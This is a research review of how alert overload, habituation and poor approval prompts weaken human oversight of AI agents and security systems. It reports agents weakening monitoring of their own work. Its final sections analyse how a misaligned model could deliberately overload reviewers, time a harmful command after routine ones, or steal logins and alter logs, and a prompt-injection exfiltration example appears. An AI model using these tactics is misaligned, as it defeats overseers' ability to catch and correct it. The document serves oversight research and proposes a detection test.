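Ranking quality was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random order gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across eight collections of alerts, the combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. One collection held 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. An analyst who read only the top 10% of it would have seen 43 of the true alerts with the combined score and about 29 with severity alone.

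Even then, only about one in 21 of the top-ranked alerts was true. That is ten times better than one in 209, but analysts would still spend most of their time on false alarms and might still learn to distrust the alerts. Uetz and colleagues did not test the ranking on analysts, so its effect on fatigue is unknown. Ndichu and colleagues similarly find that few studies of alert screening test their methods in working security centres.

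Another limitation is that the best results required waiting about half an hour, because the method scored each alert using alerts from both before and after it. When the score used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely above the average for severity alone. The method therefore suits after-the-fact review better than a guardrail that has to decide immediately.

Seven of the eight collections also came from simulated networks. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the scoring method could try to lower their own scores or create more suspicious alerts elsewhere. They argue that evasion is harder than it sounds, because one step of an attack often sets off several rules.

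### Exclusions that outlast the overload

Ranking leaves low-scoring alerts in the list, where someone can still find them. Teams can also change a rule so that it no longer raises certain alerts. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression among the habits analysts adopt when they face a constant stream of poor alerts, and warn that it creates blind spots.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* tracks what happened to such exceptions over nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 90% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 87% after three.

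The study proposes that exclusions stay in place because they stop the alerts that usually prompt people to review a rule. About half of all removals happened within six months, and removals almost stopped after two years. This timing fits the explanation but does not prove it. Maintainers also kept exclusions just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same kind of attack. But only 71 exclusions fell into that group, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

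One rule flags programs that handle Windows backup copies, as ransomware often does just before it encrypts a victim's files. Of the 27 exclusions added to the rule, 24 remain, and maintainers rewrote the other three in a slightly different form. One exclusion covers everything in the main folder for installed programs. According to a comment beside it, users should replace it with the specific programs they run, but it has not changed in the public rule for three and a half years.

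In this way, a temporary overload can leave a lasting gap. An exclusion that someone adds during a busy week keeps hiding the same kind of event after the extra alerts have stopped and reviewers have caught up. Many exclusions are also easy to match. Among those that refer to file locations, 64% would cover a program without special privileges if its file had the right name.

The evidence for the whole sequence is incomplete. Sigma's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations rather than working through one team's queue, so the study shows that exclusions last but does not show that overload caused them. The study identified exclusions automatically, and when one researcher checked a sample by hand, about 83% of the cases that could be decided were real exclusions. It observed no attacks. The remedies it proposes require little effort: giving each exclusion a review date, showing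 whether any other rule covers the same attack, and questioning broad exclusions before accepting them.

### People who oversee AI systems

Clinicians and security analysts resemble different kinds of AI overseers. An alert in a patient's record interrupts a clinician who is trying to do something else, much as a coding agent's permission request interrupts a programmer. Security analysts are more like reviewers who read flagged transcripts, because their main task is to judge alerts.

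The slowdown in Layman and Roden's experiment probably carries over to such reviewers. Participants took about 20 seconds to assess an alarm with a handful of facts, and they had a guide to interpreting those facts. A transcript of an agent's work can run to dozens of messages, and working out whether the user wanted the result may take much longer. A monitor that explains its alerts could save some of that time if its explanations are usually right.

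It is less certain that reviewers would miss harmful items they read. The chart review supports the idea that they would, for clinicians who receive many alerts at once, but the experiments with security tasks contradict it. Desensitisation is even harder to predict, because the hospital studies followed reminders that looked the same each time, whereas flagged transcripts vary.

Extra flags may not make reviewers busier if they read a fixed number of flagged transcripts each week. But reviewers could still come to trust the flags less if a larger share of the transcripts they read turned out to be harmless.

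Exclusions apply most directly to AI monitors, because their operators also face repeated false alarms. An operator tired of alerts about one harmless command can tell the monitor to ignore that command. When the monitor is a language model, this exception may be a sentence in its instructions. The Sigma study could work out from a rule's text which events an exclusion covered, but an operator who adds a sentence would have to test the monitor to learn what else it now ignores.

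## How well people review the actions of AI agents

The hospital and security studies did not establish whether reviewers miss harmful items that they look at. Research on people who use AI agents shows more clearly that they often approve a dangerous action even when it is displayed to them, and that overload is only part of the reason.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier count. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't accept everything by reflex. But they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it looks unsafe.

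Anthropic measured vigilance directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester did. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

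| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A person who sees only the few actions a monitor can't classify confidently might check them more carefully than these testers, who also had to click through all the routine ones.

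The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's stayed flat. This decline explains few of the misses. Even if the testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands and let 874 through. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose at random when to make the swap. If the swap came after a set time, the testers who had already reached 50 prompts would have been those who clicked through them fastest.

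The 13.6% figure is probably too low for developers working on their own projects, because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a low figure, since it published the result when announcing that the monitor would replace manual approval as the default. Its earlier engineering post called the monitor "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. But even if real developers blocked three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

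Anthropic's audit of flagged sessions suggests the same. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the monitor. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may prefer to approve by hand when the work is risky.

Many users have turned off some or all of the approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Some of this reflects a shift from approving actions in advance to interrupting the agent as it works. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without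 approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

Developers describe themselves as fairly careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are different people from Anthropic's testers, but self-reports are likely to be too favourable because a reviewer who misses a danger usually gets no sign of it.

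### Repeat reviewers of AI-written code

A pull request reviewer can read the whole change, far more than a permission prompt shows. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such reviewers become less strict with practice. The study drew on pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public software projects over seven months in 2025. It covered the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them, with 11,429 reviews in total.

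| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Inline comments fell by 22%, and the number of words fell by a similar amount. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less approving. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

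Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code is usually sound and reasonably come to trust it more. They may have faced a growing backlog, so that requests waited longer and eventually got approved. Or they may have got into the habit of inspecting less after many uneventful approvals.

They favour habit over well-founded trust as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. However, an inline comment usually records something the reviewer found, not how hard they looked. If the code improved, even a tireless reviewer would approve more and comment less, and both effects would be largest where the code had improved most.

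Better code could therefore explain part of the rise, and in principle all of it. If reviewers had approved every change that met a fixed standard and no others, an increase from 28% to 42% in the share of changes meeting that standard would have produced the whole rise. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality.

The other checks only slightly narrow the possible explanations. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But approval rates for agent and human code would also have diverged if the agents had improved. The typical size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, but code changes can improve without getting shorter.

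Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, which is the best evidence against improved agents as the explanation. But both rise together, and half of the reviewers had done no more than about 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Reviewers who also set the agents' tasks may have learned to ask for work that agents do well, in which case the code would have improved with the reviewer's experience, regardless of the date.

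The longer delays fit a growing backlog like the one at DataFusion. But delay and approval were almost unrelated, which counts against the idea that workload pushed reviewers into approving. The study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but weak evidence that they let worse code through. Data on how many approved changes later caused bugs would help to settle whether they did.

### Prompts that leave out the effect

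Even an attentive reviewer can fail if the approval prompt lacks the facts they need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, found that most prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line.

The text of a command may not reveal everything the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that builds a program from its source code. If an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components, the build may also run a script that reads the user's secret login key, but the approval prompt shows only the build command.

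Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

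If a user cannot tell a harmful command from a harmless one by reading it, careful reading takes time and catches nothing extra. A standing permission protects less than separate prompts, because it also covers later commands whose danger would have been obvious, but after hundreds of prompts the user cannot judge, it seems to offer the same protection for less work. One Codex prompt for an edit to a single file included an option to stop asking about the same editing command, which can change any file. In another report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

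The counts do not prove that uninformative prompts cause blanket approval. Only six reports fall into both groups, so for most of the 80 users, the evidence for that link comes from earlier research on fatigue and from what people say about their own choices. Public reports also leave out everyone who approved everything and came to no harm, so they can show how a failure happens but not how often.

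More information does not help a reviewer who looks in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants kept running tests and inspecting outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people also missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

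Zhong and colleagues suggest asking users fewer questions, and asking them later. Their file system holds an agent's changes in a separate area, and the user reviews the actual effects before making them permanent. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer decisions from the user and matched the ordinary system's 99% success rate. Nobody can undo a leak, so the system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

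### Approval screens that state the consequences

Some actions look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before them. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer would need to know the file's history to see that sending it would break the user's instructions.

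*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on requests that included cases like this. Twenty volunteers used each screen, for a total of 80, all unpaid. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
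|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is unclear whether the consequence screen works better than the log. People using the consequence screen approved 29 of 120 harmful requests, while those using the log approved 39 of 120. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the gap was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in favour of the consequence screen to 3.8 points in favour of the log. People were also about five seconds faster with the consequence screen, though the interval for that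 difference almost includes zero. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and their volunteers saw far more harmful requests than an ordinary user would. People who rarely see a harmful request may read less. The researchers also made sure that the statements of consequence were correct. In practice, a monitor has to work out the consequences, and in a separate test their monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. Reviewers may too readily trust a confident statement that is wrong.

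The consequence screen takes twice as long to use as the short description. At the median speeds, a reviewer could get through about 108 requests an hour with the consequence screen and 221 with the short description. If 221 requests arrived every hour and any the reviewer didn't reach went ahead, the short description would stop 45% of the harmful ones. The consequence screen would stop 76% of the harmful requests the reviewer reached, but the reviewer would reach only 49% of them, so it would stop 37% overall. It would stop more than the short description only if the system held unreviewed requests or sent the reviewer fewer requests.

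### Volume, habit and missing information

A reviewer may approve a harmful action because too many requests arrive at once, because earlier requests have made approval a habit, or because the screen omits something important. Hossain and colleagues isolated the effect of missing information by having every reviewer make the same number of decisions. Showing reviewers additional facts cut harmful approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%.

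*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) varied the number of prompts but not the descriptions in them. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action.

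| How the group gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model handled routine actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Their own standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. The people with standing rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting a rule may have made them feel protected.

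However, Yan's study is a weak test of heavy load, because participants spent only about two minutes on permission decisions and 18 prompts are too few to wear anyone out. Some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group approved. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

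The closest measurement of the effect of habit is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. Testers who had seen 50 prompts had usually been working for longer, so ordinary tiredness may explain part of the fall. Giving some of them a break before the dangerous command would help separate habit from tiredness. Volume is the least well measured of the three causes, because none of these experiments changed how fast requests arrived while keeping everything else the same.

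On Anthropic's figures, a dangerous command has about an 83% chance of approval early in a session and about 95% after 50 prompts. Overloading reviewers with prompts therefore cuts the risk of refusal from about one in six to one in twenty. That could be worth the effort for someone who must avoid being caught, but most dangerous commands would be approved without the extra prompts. Sending reviewers fewer prompts would not remove the opportunity, because even a rested reviewer cannot see what a prompt leaves out.

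### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame poor review on the design of the agents. Users must do their own work while supervising an agent that produces text faster than they can read it. Repeated requests for approval tire them, and the information they need is scattered across plans, tool calls and logs.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that overseeing an agent gradually makes people less able to oversee it. People who seldom do a task themselves lose the skill they need to judge it, a problem that Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Training could make this worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, because a tired user's quick approval would then reward the agent for whatever preceded it. Agents might learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage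 close reading, even if no developer intended this.

The evidence for the short-term argument is good. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and Hossain and colleagues' results show that design can make a large difference. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from people who wrote essays with chatbots, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that measured the same people's skill at overseeing agents before and after long use, and they present the training loop as a possibility. Lost skill also doesn't easily explain why so many testers missed the dangerous command early in a session.

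Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect reviewing to stay hard, but it does not show that people get worse at it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which suggests that some of them learn where to step in.

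Suggested remedies include taking regular breaks, rotating between tasks, and reviewing related actions as a batch. Users could also record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, but that would take extra time, and users tend to dislike systems that slow them down.

They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did with its swapped commands. This measures vigilance directly, unlike an approval rate. But it adds to the reviewer's load, and employers could misuse it as surveillance. Detecting a change also takes many planted errors. An organisation would need roughly 100 in each period it compares to reliably tell a catch rate of 17% from one of 5%. A large team could manage that, but a single reviewer would have to deal with a great many false emergencies.

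## Deliberate overload by attackers and by misaligned models

Rushed or tired reviewers approve many harmful actions. An attacker gains from this only if reviewers approve the attacker's own harmful action and nobody notices the overload and responds in time. Evidence on either condition is scarce, because records of an overload usually show how much work arrived but seldom why.

### Accident, opportunism and intent

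Overload can happen by accident. The people who sent Apache DataFusion more AI-written pull requests than its maintainers could review mostly meant well.

Someone may also exploit an overload they did not cause. Dark Reading's *Countering Attacks Hiding In Denial-Of-Service Smokescreens* quotes Terrence Gareau of Prolexic, a company that defended customers against floods of internet traffic. Gareau expected opportunistic criminals to notice when a company was publicly under attack and to look for openings in its network. This is a vendor's prediction, and the article gives no example of this happening.

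Some attackers cause overload on purpose. The same article reports that floods of traffic hit banks right after thieves wired money out of them.

Opportunism is probably the hardest to detect, because the opportunist adds nothing to the load and needs only to have a harmful item ready and be able to tell when the reviewers are busy.

### Getting one item skipped

Suppose a reviewer can clear 12 items an hour and normally receives 11, and that any item the reviewer does not reach goes ahead. If the reviewer picks items at random, the chance of skipping a particular one is

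1 − 12 / (items arriving each hour)

| Chance that the reviewer skips the harmful item | Items an hour | Multiple of normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 24 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 120 | 11 |
| 99% | 1,200 | 109 |

An attacker who wants near-certainty has to send about a hundred times the normal traffic, which would be hard to miss.

A much smaller rise is enough if the reviewer reads the most alarming items first. While 15 items an hour keep arriving, the reviewer never reaches the bottom of the list, so a harmful item ranked in the lowest tenth will almost certainly go ahead unread. To exploit this, the attacker has to know roughly how the reviewer ranks items and make decoys that look worse than the harmful item.

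### Informational denial of service

Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, two engineers at New York University, named this kind of attack "informational denial of service" and modeled it mathematically. The attacker creates many decoys to use up people's attention and hides real attacks among them. In one of their examples, repeated failed logins keep the staff of a nuclear power plant busy while the attacker slowly changes the reactor's temperature.

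The simpler version of the model comes from Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*. Decoys and real attacks arrive one after another at random, and each sets off an alert. The alert has a label, such as the part of the system under attack, but the reviewer has to inspect it to find out whether it is a decoy. Every new alert pulls the reviewer away from the current one. If an inspection needs time τ and alerts arrive at an average rate β, the chance of finishing before the next alert is

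e^(−β × τ)

A one-minute inspection therefore succeeds 37% of the time when one alert arrives each minute, and 5% of the time when three do. The success rate depends only on the product of the alert rate β and the inspection time τ, so an attacker can get the same result by tripling the number of alerts or by making each one take three times as long to inspect.

Huang and Zhu's remedy is software that highlights one alert in every m and mutes the rest, for example by removing the sound or using a pale colour. The reviewer can then work on the highlighted alert until m more have arrived, and the chance of finishing rises to

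e^(−βτ) × [1 + βτ + (βτ)²/2! + … + (βτ)^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

The muted alerts get no inspection at all. The table applies the formula to inspections that need one minute.

| Alerts highlighted | One alert a minute: highlighted alerts finished | One alert a minute: all alerts finished | Three alerts a minute: highlighted alerts finished | Three alerts a minute: all alerts finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
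| All | 37% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2 | 74% | 37% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 in 3 | 92% | 31% | 42% | 14% |
| 1 in 5 | 99.6% | 20% | 82% | 16% |
| 1 in 8 | Nearly 100% | 12% | 99% | 12% |

Highlighting one in five alerts helps only when the reviewer is badly overloaded. It more than triples the number of finished inspections at three alerts a minute, but nearly halves that number at one alert a minute.

Huang and Zhu also simulated a case where 60% of the alerts come from decoys, and a reviewer with enough time recognises every decoy and 90% of the real attacks. As the software highlighted fewer alerts, the share of highlighted alerts without a correct verdict fell towards 4%, the lowest figure possible under those assumptions. The overall risk also counts the muted alerts. When missing an alert did about as much harm as a correct verdict did good, this risk followed a U-shaped curve, so muting some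 alerts was the best policy. When missing an alert did far more harm, the reviewer did best to glance at as many alerts as possible.

Much of the benefit comes from assuming that the reviewer abandons the current inspection whenever a new alert arrives. At three alerts a minute, a reviewer who finished each one-minute inspection before starting another would inspect a third of them, about twice as many as with the best highlighting in the table. Highlighting every fifth alert would also be predictable, so an attacker who worked out the pattern could time a real attack to set off a muted alert.

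### Load, stress and expertise

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) presents a fuller model. In it, an experienced reviewer needs less time per alert than a beginner, and each alert that arrives during an inspection adds to the reviewer's stress. A few alerts keep the reviewer efficient, but beyond a certain number efficiency falls. Thirty seconds at half efficiency count as 15 seconds of effective inspection, which is not enough for an alert that needs 20. The reviewer can switch to a new alert that looks more urgent, but becomes less willing to switch after spending a long time on the current one.

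The software can mute up to three of the alerts that follow the one under inspection. It learns how many to mute from the reviewer's results, using reinforcement learning (trial and error). In the main simulation, new alerts arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and inspecting a real attack took 15 to 20 seconds. Muting lowered the simulated risk by 16% to 20%, depending on the alert's label. The best policy was always to mute the next three alerts, the most the simulation allowed, so muting more might have worked better.

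Muting made no difference when a decoy took a tenth of the resources of a real attack and decoys exceeded 80% of the total, although Huang and Zhu say elsewhere in the paper that muting reduces the risk whatever the attacker's strategy. An AI agent can produce minor events with very few resources, so this case is more relevant to overseers of AI than cases where decoys take more resources to produce.

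These simulations are a poor test of the fourth premise. "Risk" here is a sum of assumed costs, and an unresolved alert costs $300 whether it comes from a decoy or a real attack, so the figure does not show how many real attacks got past the reviewer. The simulated attacker also launches nearly 5,000 real attacks a day, on a daily budget of $270 and with 80% decoys, whereas a thief or a misaligned model may need only one harmful act to succeed.

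Huang and Zhu ran no experiments on people. They took the link between stress and efficiency from the Yerkes–Dodson law, named after a 1908 study that used mice. They based the reluctance to switch on research into the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it. The inspection times come from earlier work on choosing which alerts security analysts should investigate, and the costs are estimates based on analysts' pay and likely losses. Their results depend on these assumptions about attention, so the experiments with security analysts and Claude Code testers are better evidence of how attention works.

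The evidence that attackers can produce decoys is firmer. Huang and Zhu cite two earlier projects that built tools to set off false alarms in Snort, a widely used intrusion detector. The tests showed that Snort would raise the alarms, but not how analysts would respond.

### Floods against banks

Dark Reading, citing security firms that knew of the cases, reported that computers infected with DirtJumper malware flooded several financial institutions with traffic immediately after fraudulent wire transfers, usually of six-figure dollar sums. According to a report by Dell SecureWorks, the floods were an attempt to disrupt the banks' response.

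The firms appear to have inferred intent from the timing, which can be good evidence. If a bank had ten floods a year at random times, the chance of one starting within an hour after a given transfer would be about 0.1%, so a few such matches would be hard to explain as coincidence. But the article does not give the number of cases, or how many fraudulent transfers had no flood after them. Investigators may also search hardest for fraud around the time of a flood, which would make matches look more common than they are. The firms sold protection against such attacks, and the article quotes no bank.

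The transfer had already gone through when the flood began, so even if the thieves planned every flood, these cases do not show overload causing anyone to skip a check. The thieves stood to gain time before the bank traced the money or tried to recall it, so the cases support the fifth premise more than the fourth. The floods also may not have depended on taking up employees' attention. Kevin Houle of Dell SecureWorks said that a flood could also prevent access to particular systems, which would stop even an alert employee from responding.

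A flood may also prompt a bank to search for whatever the flood was meant to hide. Vann Abernethy of NSFOCUS, another company that defended against floods, advised having one team deal with the flood while a separate team looks for other attacks.

### The 2025 honeypot diary

A honeypot is a computer set up to attract attacks so that researchers can study them. *Distracting the Analyst for Fun and Profit* (House, 2025), a guest diary for the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a flood of connection requests to one honeypot. Between 31 March and 20 April 2025, it received 2,389,339 requests that appeared to come from 6,039 addresses.

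The flood was far too slow to shut down a modern service. It averaged little more than one request a second over the three weeks, and about 12 a second in a sample from the first wave. House also doubted that the traffic was a scan for open connections, partly because so many computers were unlikely to scan the honeypot at once. House called a smokescreen for another attack "another possibility", since an analyst could waste a lot of time on such traffic.

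The diary gives very little evidence of intent. The honeypot logged no significant attack beyond its usual daily traffic. A few addresses from the first wave also requested files from its web server, but House does not treat this as the hidden attack.

The traffic may also have come from a reflection attack, which House does not discuss. In a reflection attack, the sender forges the victim's address on requests to many servers, which then send their replies to the victim. House believed that the source addresses were probably forged. In the first wave, 86% of them belonged to one internet provider in Bangladesh, and the ten busiest sent almost identical numbers of requests, between 1,027 and 1,030 each. This pattern would fit an attack on the provider that used the honeypot as one of many servers. If so, House was distracted by an attack that was not aimed at the honeypot.

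### How OWASP and MITRE define the threat

Two organisations that catalogue security threats now include flooding the people who oversee AI. One is OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" among 17 threats to AI agents. In its hypothetical scenarios, attackers give reviewers too many requests, artificial deadlines and complicated decisions, so the reviewers rush approvals and check less carefully.

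MITRE's entry on chaff data defines the harm more narrowly, as time that the victim's staff waste on review. A flood can meet that definition without any harmful action getting through. A case would support the fourth premise only if it fit OWASP's description, in which people approve something they would otherwise have stopped.

OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions and saving people's attention for high-risk anomalies. This would reduce the number of requests people have to review, but it would also give attackers a reason to make harmful actions look low-risk, since no person would see them.

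In OWASP's scenarios for this threat, an outside attacker does the flooding. A separate entry covers agents that develop harmful strategies of their own "without direct malicious input". Its scenarios include an agent that prevents its own shutdown and one that lies to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, but none involves an agent that wears down its reviewers.

### What a misaligned model would need

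To overload its overseers on purpose, a model would need a motive, some knowledge of their capacity, a way to increase their load, and a way to place the harmful act where they would miss it.

A misaligned model would need a reason to prefer overload to other methods. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how a "scheming" model, one that pursues aims its users do not expect, might attack human oversight. Such a model might use badly secured tools to get a reviewer's login details and then act as the reviewer. If it could write to the log files, it could hide what it had done. With enough access, it might also limit people's ability to intervene.

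Any of these would work better for a model than overload and would draw less attention. Overload would be useful mainly to a model without such access, so models may become more likely to use it as companies secure everything else.

An agent can easily learn some things about oversight capacity. If it has to wait for approvals, it can measure the wait and infer how busy the reviewers are. Anthropic has published how Claude Code checks commands and how many refusals stop a session. An agent would not normally see the queue of transcripts that people read afterwards, but some agents already help to sort flagged cases, which could show them how large the backlog is.

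An agent can also add load by splitting a task into more steps, asking for approval more often, or writing code that takes longer to understand. One session has little effect on a large organisation, though. At Anthropic, where monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, a hundred extra flags would add 0.1%. Many copies of the model would have to add load together to matter at that scale. They might not need to communicate, because their shared training could give them all a tendency to produce work that is hard to check. A developer who compared that model's sessions with those of other models would have a good chance of noticing this tendency.

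An agent can time a harmful act most easily within a single session, where it controls the order of its own actions and can put a dangerous command after a long run of routine ones. It doesn't need to know about a company-wide queue, and it overloads only one person. But waiting adds only a modest advantage, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

A model also gains little by overloading reviewers who already read very few of the flagged transcripts, because the chance that they will read any particular one is already close to zero. It would gain most where people check almost everything, as with large payments. But those systems are also the most likely to hold an action until someone has checked it, and if they do, overload only delays the action.

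### From capability to documented behaviour

OWASP, MITRE, and Ditz and colleagues do not document any case of a model deliberately overloading its overseers. OWASP's scenarios are hypothetical, MITRE rates its technique as feasible rather than demonstrated, and the scheming examples from Ditz and colleagues involve stolen logins and altered logs. The argument that a model might deliberately overload its overseers is based on what models can do and how people behave under load.

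In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. These agents changed the monitoring directly, which is a different problem from overloading it, and an agent that can do this has no need to give the monitoring more work than it can handle.

The main objection to the idea of a model flooding its overseers is that it would be caught. Flooding is one of the most noticeable methods available, so a model trying to avoid attention would have reason not to use it. An outside attacker can hide behind thousands of forged addresses, but a company knows which model produced each action. It can limit how much that model submits, pause it, or look more closely at everything it has done.

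This objection is strong against a sudden flood but weaker against a slow increase. Ordinary AI work is already growing quickly, as the rise in code changes at Meta suggests, so an extra 1% a week would be hard to notice. Yet it compounds to 68% over a year. At that rate, a reviewer who can clear 12 items an hour and now receives nine would be over capacity in about 29 weeks.

However, a slow increase gives the company time to hire reviewers or automate some of the checks, as it would for any other growth. The company may also replace the model during that time, so successive versions would have to share the same aim. And the model would still have to choose the right moment for the harmful act.

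A misaligned model seems more likely to exploit an existing backlog than to create one. Growth in ordinary work may be enough to overload oversight. The model would not have to produce an unusual amount of work, so neither a limit on its output nor an alarm about rising traffic would stop it.

### Testing for strategic load

Researchers could test whether an agent puts more load on its reviewers when it has a harmful goal to hide. The agent would do the same main task many times. In half of the runs, it would also have a harmful side goal that a reviewer would reject. In the other half, it would have a harmless side goal that takes the same number of steps, so that extra work alone could not explain a difference in load. Within each half, the agent would learn in some runs that the reviewers had plenty of time, and in the others that they were behind and that requests went ahead if no one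 reviewed them.

The researchers would count approval requests per completed task. They would also measure how long reviewers took on each request, because a model can add load by making requests harder to judge. The reviewers would not know which kind of run they were seeing. If the model was overloading its reviewers on purpose, the harmful goal should increase the load most when the model believed the reviewers were short of time. A similar increase whether or not the model believed this would suggest a side effect, such as the model asking more questions when it is uneasy about a task.

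A large effect would be easy to find, but a small one would take many runs. Suppose the agent normally makes 20 requests per task, with a standard deviation of 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of two requests between two settings, at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 250 runs in each. Checking whether the increase was two requests larger when reviewers were short of time would take about 500 runs in each of the four settings.

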